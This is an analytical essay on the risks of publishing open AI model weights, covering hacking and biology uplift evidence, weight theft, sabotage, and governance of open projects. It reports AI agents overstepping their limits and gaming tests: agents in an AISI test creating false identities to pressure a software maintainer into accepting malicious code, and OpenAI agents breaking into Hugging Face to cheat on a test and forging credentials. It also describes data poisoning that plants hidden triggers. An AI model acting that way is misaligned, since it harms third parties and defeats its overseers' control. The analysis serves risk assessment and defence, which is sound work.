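Withdrawing a file achieves little once people have copied it. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a program that lets language models plan and carry out break-ins to computer networks, and later said it was meant only for authorised security tests. The developer took it down in October because criminals and spies were using it. By then other people had made their own versions, including a commercial one, which are still spreading, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX contains no model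 of its own, but a developer that regretted publishing a model's weights would also be unable to recall the copies.

A laboratory that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. That is a good reason to wait if better evidence about the danger is likely to arrive soon, but a poor reason to wait indefinitely, since no amount of testing will show that a capable model is harmless.

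### Marginal risk and its baseline

Almost any useful tool helps some criminals, so the fact that criminals use a model doesn't settle whether its developer should have published it. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds, given the tools people already have:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. Marginal risk can be negative, because a release may help defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause.

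The second term is the baseline, and many disputes about open models arise because people assume different baselines. The numbers below are invented.

| What attackers can use | Successful attacks a year | Added by the new model, from this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and manuals | 40 | 20 |
| The same, plus hosted models with safeguards | 50 | 10 |
| The same, plus existing open-weight models | 58 | 2 |
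| The same, plus the new model's weights | 60 | – |

The number of extra attacks attributed to a new model depends on what it is compared with. A critic who compares it with a search engine might count 20, while a supporter who compares it with last month's open-weight models might count two, and both could be correct. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single laboratory can't remove other developers' models from the internet, so it should compare its release with what attackers will have anyway. A government or treaty body that sets rules for many developers can influence what attackers will have, so it should compare a world in which all those developers publish their models with one in which none do.

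If every laboratory uses the narrow baseline, harm can build up even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. For example, if each release raises expected harm by 5% over the level the previous one left, expected harm is 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63).

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on the misuse of open models and found that most of it didn't measure marginal risk well enough to support a conclusion. More recent work on hacking and biology provides some of the missing measurements.

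### How close open models are in hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from problems for people with little security experience to ones for experts with ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

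AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on this network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Based on both kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

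Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag, which fits the same range but is for a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

Estimates of the lag also depend on how reliable an attack has to be. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the open model Kimi K3, which completed it in one of ten attempts. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models succeed in six or seven. If one success is enough, the open model was about three months behind. An attacker who needs an attack to work most of the time would still not have an open model that can do it.

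K3 was much weaker at another task, turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. It never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards didn't block the attempts. The closed models were tested with some of their safeguards switched off, and members of the public who use them face filters that K3's users don't.

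Closed models have improved a lot since then. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network whose designers had not planted a route for an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

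Zero Energy was an easier target than a well-run company. It had no security staff, some Windows protections were off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, if open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, people will be able to download a model with similar skills in 2027. AISI warns that the measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

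### What attackers have done

Attackers already use models from developers that publish their weights. *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (IANS Research, 2026) reports that one person, probably working alone, used DeepSeek and a free AI agent program against 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. The attacker had tried Claude and other models first. Unit 42, the research group that investigated the case, found that DeepSeek searched for targets and started attacks without help. However, the confirmed damage came from flaws the attacker exploited by hand.

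ARTEX users also prefer Chinese models. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common because they are capable and cheap and have few visible guardrails. Attackers using ARTEX have taken personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX servers whose owners had accidentally exposed their records, and three of them were set up to use American models. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that guardrails interfered only with an attacker using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

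Closed models' safeguards protect fewer people when attackers can easily switch to a permissive open model, so permissive open models cause harm that a study of either kind of model alone would miss. But one more permissive model adds less harm when attackers already have several to choose from.

It is also unclear from the records how much the published weights mattered. DeepSeek publishes its models but also sells hosted access to them, and an attacker who paid for that access didn't need the weights. In that case, a stricter operator could have stopped the attack by closing the account. The weights matter more to attackers who would otherwise lose access, or who don't want any company to see what they are doing.

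Some criminals run models themselves. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models that people had left reachable over the internet. They found hundreds whose owners had removed the guardrails, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of these, or about 2% of all the models observed, could enable harm. The share among the other three quarters is unknown. Flashpoint, which sells information about criminals to companies, also found criminals running models without safeguards on private systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026).

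Price affects misuse too. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that a Chinese hacking group used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single break-in with ARTEX. At AISI's rates, those tokens would cost roughly $1,200 with Opus and $17 with V4-Pro. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 hadn't recorded any attacks with Kimi K3, the stronger model, and thinks it costs too much to run. So the most capable open model isn't necessarily the one that adds most to crime in its first months.

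TeamT5 also says that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. That increase may overstate what the models contributed, because the groups could have grown for other reasons, and some also used ChatGPT and Claude Code. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the South Korean attacker ran Claude Code and Grok alongside DeepSeek.

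Much of this activity also fails. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, ARTEX agents exchanged 400,791 messages and earned the attacker nothing. They sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Biological weapons are the more frightening case, but the evidence is thinner and mostly indirect. The largest public experiment is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic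 sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. They also tended to get further through every task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

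The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

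The trial used only closed models, but with the filters off, they gave participants roughly what an open-weight model of equal ability would. Open-weight models caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests some time ago, so the trial is reasonable, if indirect, evidence about what novices could do with open-weight models already on the internet. It can't show what novices could do with the closed models of late 2026, or with the open ones that will match them. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

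Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Companies have been similarly cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and his co-authors value open-weight models for research and for people with few resources, but point out that nobody can recall the weights and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

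On this evidence, publishing a model of mid-2025 ability probably adds little to the danger from complete beginners. The argument for publishing a much stronger model needs new tests, because a modest effect in 2025 is very weak evidence of how large the effect would be two years later.

### The months before repairs are finished

A delay before open models gain a hacking capability gives defenders time to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Suppose open models match a capability L months after closed models reach it, and defenders need R months from then to repair their systems. Attackers can then use the capability against unrepaired systems for R − L months, or not at all if R is smaller than L.

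AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, so if repairs take nine months, exposure lasts two to five months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model with the same skills would arrive between January and April 2027. Defenders who started repairs in September would finish in June 2027. All the repair times in this table are assumptions.

| Case | Open models match after | Repairs take | Exposure |
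|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4–7 months | 9 months | 2–5 months |
| Open models lag as they did in 2025 | 6–10 months | 9 months | 0–3 months |
| Defenders work three times as fast | 4–7 months | 3 months | None |
| Defenders get the closed model 3 months late | 4–7 months | 9 months after access | 5–8 months |
| Old equipment that takes two years to replace | 4–7 months | 24 months | 17–20 months |

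No single repair time suits every organisation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to fix flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A large technology company can do that for much of its software, but a hospital with scanners that nobody updates can't. The centre advises disconnecting such systems, which removes the exposure at once but may stop the hospital from using the equipment properly.

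Delaying attackers' access to the model reduces total exposure by more than it shortens the period of exposure, because defenders keep repairing systems during the delay. Suppose 900 systems need repair and defenders finish 100 a month. If attackers get the model after four months, 500 systems are still unrepaired, and the exposure over the next five months is 1,250 system-months (500 × 5 ÷ 2). If they get it after seven months, 200 systems are unrepaired, and the exposure over the next two months is 200 system-months (200 × 2 ÷ 2). The three extra months of delay shorten the period of exposure by 60% and reduce total exposure by 84%.

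The example leaves out attackers who use the closed model in the meantime by getting past its safeguards, and those who wait to adopt the open one until it is cheap. The larger problem is that new capabilities keep coming. If closed models make an important jump every six months and repairs take nine, defenders will start the second set of repairs before they have finished the first.

### Open models for defenders

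Defenders need capable models too, and closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's staff asked leading Western closed models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) and other reports.

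Nvidia cited the case when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that wants defenders everywhere to have open AI tools. In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that Anthropic had never called for a ban. But he thought open access could help attackers more than defenders in some areas, and he wanted rigorous tests before each release to settle the question.

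How an open release affects misuse depends heavily on how quickly defenders act. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that criminals can change tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. Suppose a new model enables ten more successful attacks a year, but would prevent 15 if every defender used it. With all defenders using it, the release would reduce successful attacks by five a year. If only half used it, they would prevent 7.5, and successful attacks would rise by 2.5.

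The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them. An operator could meet that need by giving defenders vetted accounts, but a defender would have to arrange one before the attack and then send records of the break-in, possibly including passwords, to another company. A small organisation in a poor country may never get such an account. For these defenders, an open model is worth having even if it is some way behind the best closed one.

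The case is weaker evidence for publishing a much more powerful model. Hugging Face carried out its investigation with a model that was already available and that CAISI had found to be well below the strongest closed models in hacking skill. Like the risk, the benefit to defenders should be measured at the margin, by how much more they could do with the new weights than with the open models they already have.

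### Precautions before the weights go out

Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to take precautions before release. The most durable one is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Users can quickly train a model to stop refusing requests for what it has learned, but they would have to teach it the missing material from scratch. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and other groups tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text did not bring the filtered models to the level of unfiltered ones, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities.

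The models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a well-funded group could afford much more retraining than the researchers tried. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the request, so filtering is less effective against someone who already has the right documents. Filtering hardly works against hacking, because the knowledge that helps a model attack software is largely the same knowledge that helps it write and repair software. A developer that removed it would have a poor programming assistant. A fully open project also has to describe its training data well enough for others to rebuild the model, without giving them a list of what it removed.

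A developer can also find out how dangerous an altered version of its model could be by making one itself. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers further trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 in both areas, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of the open-weight models that people could already download. OpenAI took these results as a reason to publish.

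This is the right test because it measures the model attackers could have, rather than the version the developer releases with safeguards, and uses existing open models as the baseline. But it covers only what the testers could achieve at the time, and attackers will have years to combine the same weights with better programs and training methods. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result, so an outside body should repeat the work, and not many countries have one that could. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include several Chinese AI companies, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in areas such as the governance of open-source AI.

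In a staged release, the developer offers hosted access, watches how people use the model, and publishes the weights later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four versions of increasing size over nine months. In the starting example, an open project whose model would come out four months after the closed ones could end the exposure by waiting another five. This works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. If a rival does so after two months, defenders gain only two months. That can still be worthwhile for hacking, because defenders get a lot done in that time. It helps much less in biology, where vaccines and better detection take years.

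Withholding only certain capabilities seems like the best compromise, but those capabilities have to be absent from the published weights. A laboratory could publish a general model and give only vetted users hosted access to a version with extra training in finding software flaws. Refusals like those in the public version of Astra may be enough for a hosted model, but somebody could remove them from a downloaded copy by retraining it. Leaving out a capability is easier in specialised models. The Arc Institute in California excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its open model of DNA, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability with further training.

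Filtering therefore seems most useful against biological misuse, because developers can separate much of the dangerous knowledge from the rest. Delay is most useful against hacking, because it gives defenders time to repair what attackers would use. Neither helps if a bad test result has no consequences. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when it was available only as a hosted model. They found that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot published the weights by 27 July, as it had planned before the assessment came out.

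## Protecting an open project from theft and sabotage

Delaying a release protects nobody if someone steals the weights first. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta had sent the file to many people it didn't supervise. A project with dozens of member states would also have to send its weights to many people it didn't supervise if every member wanted a copy before release.

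An open project also has to worry about sabotage:

| Danger | What the attacker gains | If the project will publish everything |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of unreleased weights | A head start, perhaps with a version that has no safeguards | Matters until release |
| An insider working for a state | Weights, methods or a chance to alter the model | Matters throughout |
| Tampering with shared code or data | A hidden fault in every copy | Matters throughout, and more as more people use the model |
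| An attack on the site that distributes the model | Harmful files that appear to come from the project | Matters from release onwards |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. An open project therefore needs secrecy mainly between training and release. Someone who steals the weights a week before publication has them a week early. If the project had planned to wait five months so that defenders could repair their software, a theft could cost them all of that time. Some material has to stay secret permanently, such as users' conversations, reports of unrepaired flaws and any version the project has decided never to publish.

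### More copies, more ways in

If each site holding the weights had a 2% chance of a successful theft each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 17% with nine sites (1 − 0.98⁹) and 54% with 38, one for each WAICO signatory. The true figures are unknown, and the least careful site would probably be much worse than the average. But a country can vote on a model without storing it. If the 38 members kept the weights at only three sites, the risk would be 6%.

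Hiring is harder to restrict, because member countries expect the project to hire their citizens. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed about what the most capable states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Even an employee who was loyal when hired may be easy to threaten if their family lives under a hostile government.

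RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that protecting an organisation is much harder if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A shared laboratory has this problem at every site, since each host government controls the police, the power supply and the border. The laboratory also has to decide whose intelligence service will protect it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only governments can provide the counter-intelligence needed against the strongest attackers. If rivals own the laboratory, the agency that protects the staff could also spy on them.

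Open membership reduces one motive for theft. A government that will receive the weights in three months has less reason to risk a scandal by stealing them now, though this is less true if the model would give it a military advantage during those three months.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each one should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
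|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

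The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a laboratory could reach level 5 and still publish a model that somebody had sabotaged.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from the leading AI companies, has begun to turn the top level into detailed rules. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers sabotage as well as theft. The laboratory's network would be cut off from the internet, and the weights would be kept in an even more isolated part of that network, called a weight enclave. Each enclave would be in one building and run only tested and signed programs. Important operations on the weights would need two people's approval.

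The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave the enclave. At an assumed limit of 100 kilobytes a second, sending out Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take six months. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of answers a second, plenty for a research laboratory. But giving everyone on Earth one 1,000-token answer a day would mean sending out about 32 terabytes daily, about twenty times the size of K3's file. The limit therefore suits a model with few users. A public service would have to run outside the isolated network, with weaker protection.

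Members of a joint project would also find it hard to contribute computing time from their own data centres. Training one model across several sites requires exchanging enormous amounts of data, and under the draft anything above the enclave's limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make such training infeasible. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

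RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the methods used to build models. Someone can pass on an important method in a short conversation, whereas copying the weights means moving a very large file. A project that publishes its training code can ignore much of the risk of theft, except for methods it hasn't published yet.

The standard has had little testing. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock level-5 data centres with AI companies. The task force hopes to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's defences had an unplanned test in July 2026, when its own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The draft standard treats AI models as possible insider threats but doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for them.

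### A. Q. Khan at URENCO

The closest precedent for a shared laboratory with a dangerous secret is URENCO, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded under the Treaty of Almelo in 1971. It enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the lighter atoms needed in reactor fuel from the heavier ones. The same centrifuges can produce material for bombs, so the three governments classified the designs.

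Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, worked for a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner, never for URENCO itself. Within a week of joining the subcontractor, FDO, in May 1972, he visited the plant at Almelo without clearance, and he returned many times with his employers' consent, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that the building with the centrifuges had a snack shop and that workers without full clearance often passed through.

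All three governments were supposed to approve access for anyone from a fourth country, but a Dutch security officer never told their joint commission about Khan and later had to retire because of it. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, says Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. People saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

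Nothing in the British file suggests that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, which may have changed his intentions. If so, even a perfect background check in 1972 would have found nothing, and only continued checks could have caught him.

Khan's superiors moved him off the centrifuge work in 1975, after they caught him reading secret papers he hadn't been assigned, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. He left for Pakistan at the end of the year. A Dutch official told Time that Khan had also made a list of the plant's suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts from European companies, including 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan kept asking his former colleagues for more information.

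The Dutch government didn't recognise how serious the Khan case was until 1979. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why it had taken four years to tell London (Hansard, 1980). The prime minister had received a confidential Dutch report but would not discuss its findings. When the Dutch government published a version, it said investigators couldn't establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, according to the Dutch archive Kernenergie in Nederland. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict. Centrifuge technology from URENCO later turned up in Iran and Libya as well as Pakistan.

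URENCO's members had a sensible rule, but it relied on a security officer to report his own country's mistake. An AI project could enforce the same rule with software. For example, its computers could keep a file locked to a new employee until officials from several member states had approved access.

### Machines their owners can't inspect

After the thefts, the governments tightened their protection of the centrifuge designs and later separated the designs from the ownership of the plants. The know-how is now held by ETC, a company in which URENCO and the French firm Areva (now Orano) each took a half share in 2006. Hibbs and Rengifo explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013) that ETC's centrifuges are in principle "black boxes" even to the companies that run the plants. The operator of the plant in New Mexico feeds in uranium and sells what comes out, without access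 to the technology inside.

ETC has had to share limited design information with American nuclear regulators, who wanted to check that the plant was safe, and with people assembling the machines. Shareholders get only what they need to operate their plants safely. A committee of the British, Dutch, French and German governments oversees the secrets, and shareholders have no seat on it.

An AI project could similarly send members sealed servers that run a model without revealing its weights. A ministry could then process tax records on its own premises, and the project could keep the weights secret. But the comparison with centrifuges fails in several ways:

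- Copying: Khan's designs were useful only after Pakistan had spent years buying parts and building machines, which gave other governments time to interfere. A stolen copy of K3 takes a few hours to transfer and runs on sixteen chips.
- Detection: inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing. A copied file leaves the original intact.
- Output: enriched uranium reveals little about how to build a centrifuge, but someone can train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers.
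- Seals: according to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of current AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack, and a government with a server in its basement has plenty of time to try.

The larger difference is that URENCO intends to keep its designs secret permanently, while an open project intends to publish. Sealed servers make sense for a withheld model, or for a few months before release. Used permanently, they would leave members dependent on the manufacturer, although the manufacturer wouldn't see their data.

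### Sabotage in shared code

A saboteur can do more damage to an open project than a thief, because any flaw the saboteur plants can reach everyone who downloads the project's work. A clear example is the attack on xz, a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it largely alone. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control.

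Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program used in Linux, and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden back door that would have let its author run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most widely used versions of Linux hadn't yet adopted the altered program. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, though many experts suspect a state because of the patience involved.

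In this case, openness let a stranger gain control of important software, but it also let Freund, an outsider, examine the program and warn everyone. He found the fault partly by luck, so a project shouldn't count on volunteers noticing the next one.

AI agents can now attempt something similar in days. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during hacking tests between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of its 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

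AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off filters that apply to ordinary users. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agents to act as if the task could not be done by permitted means. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in normal use. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. An attacker could run thousands of such attempts, and most maintainers are not paid to resist them. An open project could require two reviewers from different countries to approve every change. Strangers could still contribute, but they would wait longer for approval.

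Training data is even harder to review than code. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to make models of up to 13 billion weights write nonsense after a certain phrase. A more harmful fault might be harder to plant, but a project that accepts text from all its members can't expect to find 250 bad documents among billions. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automatic screening, but say the best screening methods still fail against skilled attackers.

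### Attacks on the hub

Most people get open models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face, so an attacker who controlled one could reach users of many projects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which ran their code when the site processed it. Over a weekend they spread to several internal systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They took internal datasets and passwords, but the company found no evidence that they altered any public model.

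OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were mainly looking for answers to a difficult hacking test so they could cheat on it. They gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, so an attacker who wanted to replace models might have done far more harm. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood studied only the events of 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

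Attackers can also misuse a hub without breaking into it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told American officials that in February 2026 the security firm Koi.ai found 824 harmful add-ons on ClawHub, an open marketplace for AI agents. That was about one in thirteen of the roughly 10,700 add-ons there. Checking every upload by hand would catch more of them, but small contributors could no longer publish immediately.

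### What each protection costs in openness

| Protection | What it guards against | Main gap | Openness it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated sites | Theft over a network | Insiders and the host government | Most members' staff can't work on the unreleased model |
| Shared custody | One member taking or releasing the stored weights | The weights have to be whole when the model runs | A minority of members can block use or publication |
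| Inspection on the premises | Concealed faults and broken promises | Inspectors see only what the project shows them | Only approved inspectors can look |
| Signed releases | Altered copies | A dishonest or careless signer | Almost none |
| Reproducible builds | Differences between the published code and the finished program | Faults in the code itself | None; the project has to publish more |

Shared custody usually means splitting the key that unlocks the weights, because the key is much smaller than the weights. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this with geometry. If the key is 7, for example, the line y = 7 + 3x can encode it. One member receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 where x is zero, but one point lies on infinitely many lines, so it doesn't reveal the key. Curves with more bends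 take more points to determine, so they can require more members, such as six of nine in Forethought's plan.

Suppose nine members each hold one part of the model's weights, any six parts are enough to rebuild it, and each member has a 2% chance of having its part stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief collects six parts is about one in 200 million. If each member stored the whole file instead, the chance of at least one theft would be 17%. The real risk of losing six parts is much higher than this estimate, because the members would probably use similar software with the same flaws. Four members could also keep the model locked by refusing to take part. The protection ends when the members combine their parts to run the model, because the full weights are then on machines in somebody's territory.

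On-site inspection lets members examine unreleased code or weights without taking copies. Since 2010, Huawei has paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearance study its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Inspectors of an AI project would have the same difficulty unless the project could prove which model it was running.

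Signed releases are the easiest protection to add. The project computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. If anyone alters a single weight, the fingerprint changes. The researcher in Tehran could download a model from a mirror in Brazil and check that it matched the original. A signature shows who approved a file, but that person may have sabotaged it, as Jia Tan did when he signed compromised versions of xz as a legitimate maintainer. Keys can also be stolen. OpenAI's agents took a signing key from one of the company's own servers and used it to forge administrator credentials. A project should therefore keep its key offline and require several members to act together to use it.

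A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same file the project released. This would have helped with xz, because part of the attack was in the release package but not in the public source code. Model weights are harder to reproduce. Computers round numbers at each step, so chips that add them in a different order get slightly different results, and the differences grow over a long training run. Repeating Apertus 1.5's training would also cost about $7.4 million.

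Members could divide that work if the project published 100 checkpoints and the exact order of the data. Each member could repeat a few stretches of training and check whether the result was close to the next checkpoint. The full check would cost each of 38 members about $195,000. It could reveal a large unauthorised change to the weights, though a small one might be hidden by rounding errors. It would not detect poisoned data, because anyone who trained on the same documents would reproduce the same fault.

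## What stops an open project from closing later

The people who run an open project can later close it. They can keep the next model private, add conditions to its licence or sell the site that distributes it, though they can't recall weights that others have already downloaded. They will be tempted to close the project whenever they would gain more than they lose, so how far their promise of openness can be trusted depends largely on how much they would lose by breaking it.

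Suppose closing would bring a company $100 million a year, but customers worth $130 million a year would move to an open copy that somebody else maintains. The company would lose a net $30 million a year by closing, so it stays open. If nobody else can maintain a copy, the company gains the full $100 million by closing.

### Devices that bind the founder

| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who could carry on without the founder |
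|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable licence | Nobody, for copies already published; the founder, for later versions | Any user the founder sues | Anyone with a copy |
| Copyright spread over many contributors | All the contributors together | Any contributor | Anyone with a copy |
| Non-profit control | The non-profit's board, within charity law | Usually a state attorney general | Nobody, unless the work is public |
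| Asset lock | The legislature | A regulator | A similar body that inherits the assets |
| Veto share | Its holder | Its holder, in court | Nobody, unless the work is public |
| Treaty | Member states, under its amendment rule | Other member states | Members that hold copies |
| Independent custodians | The parties to the deposit contract | The custodians and anyone else the contract names | Whoever receives the copies |

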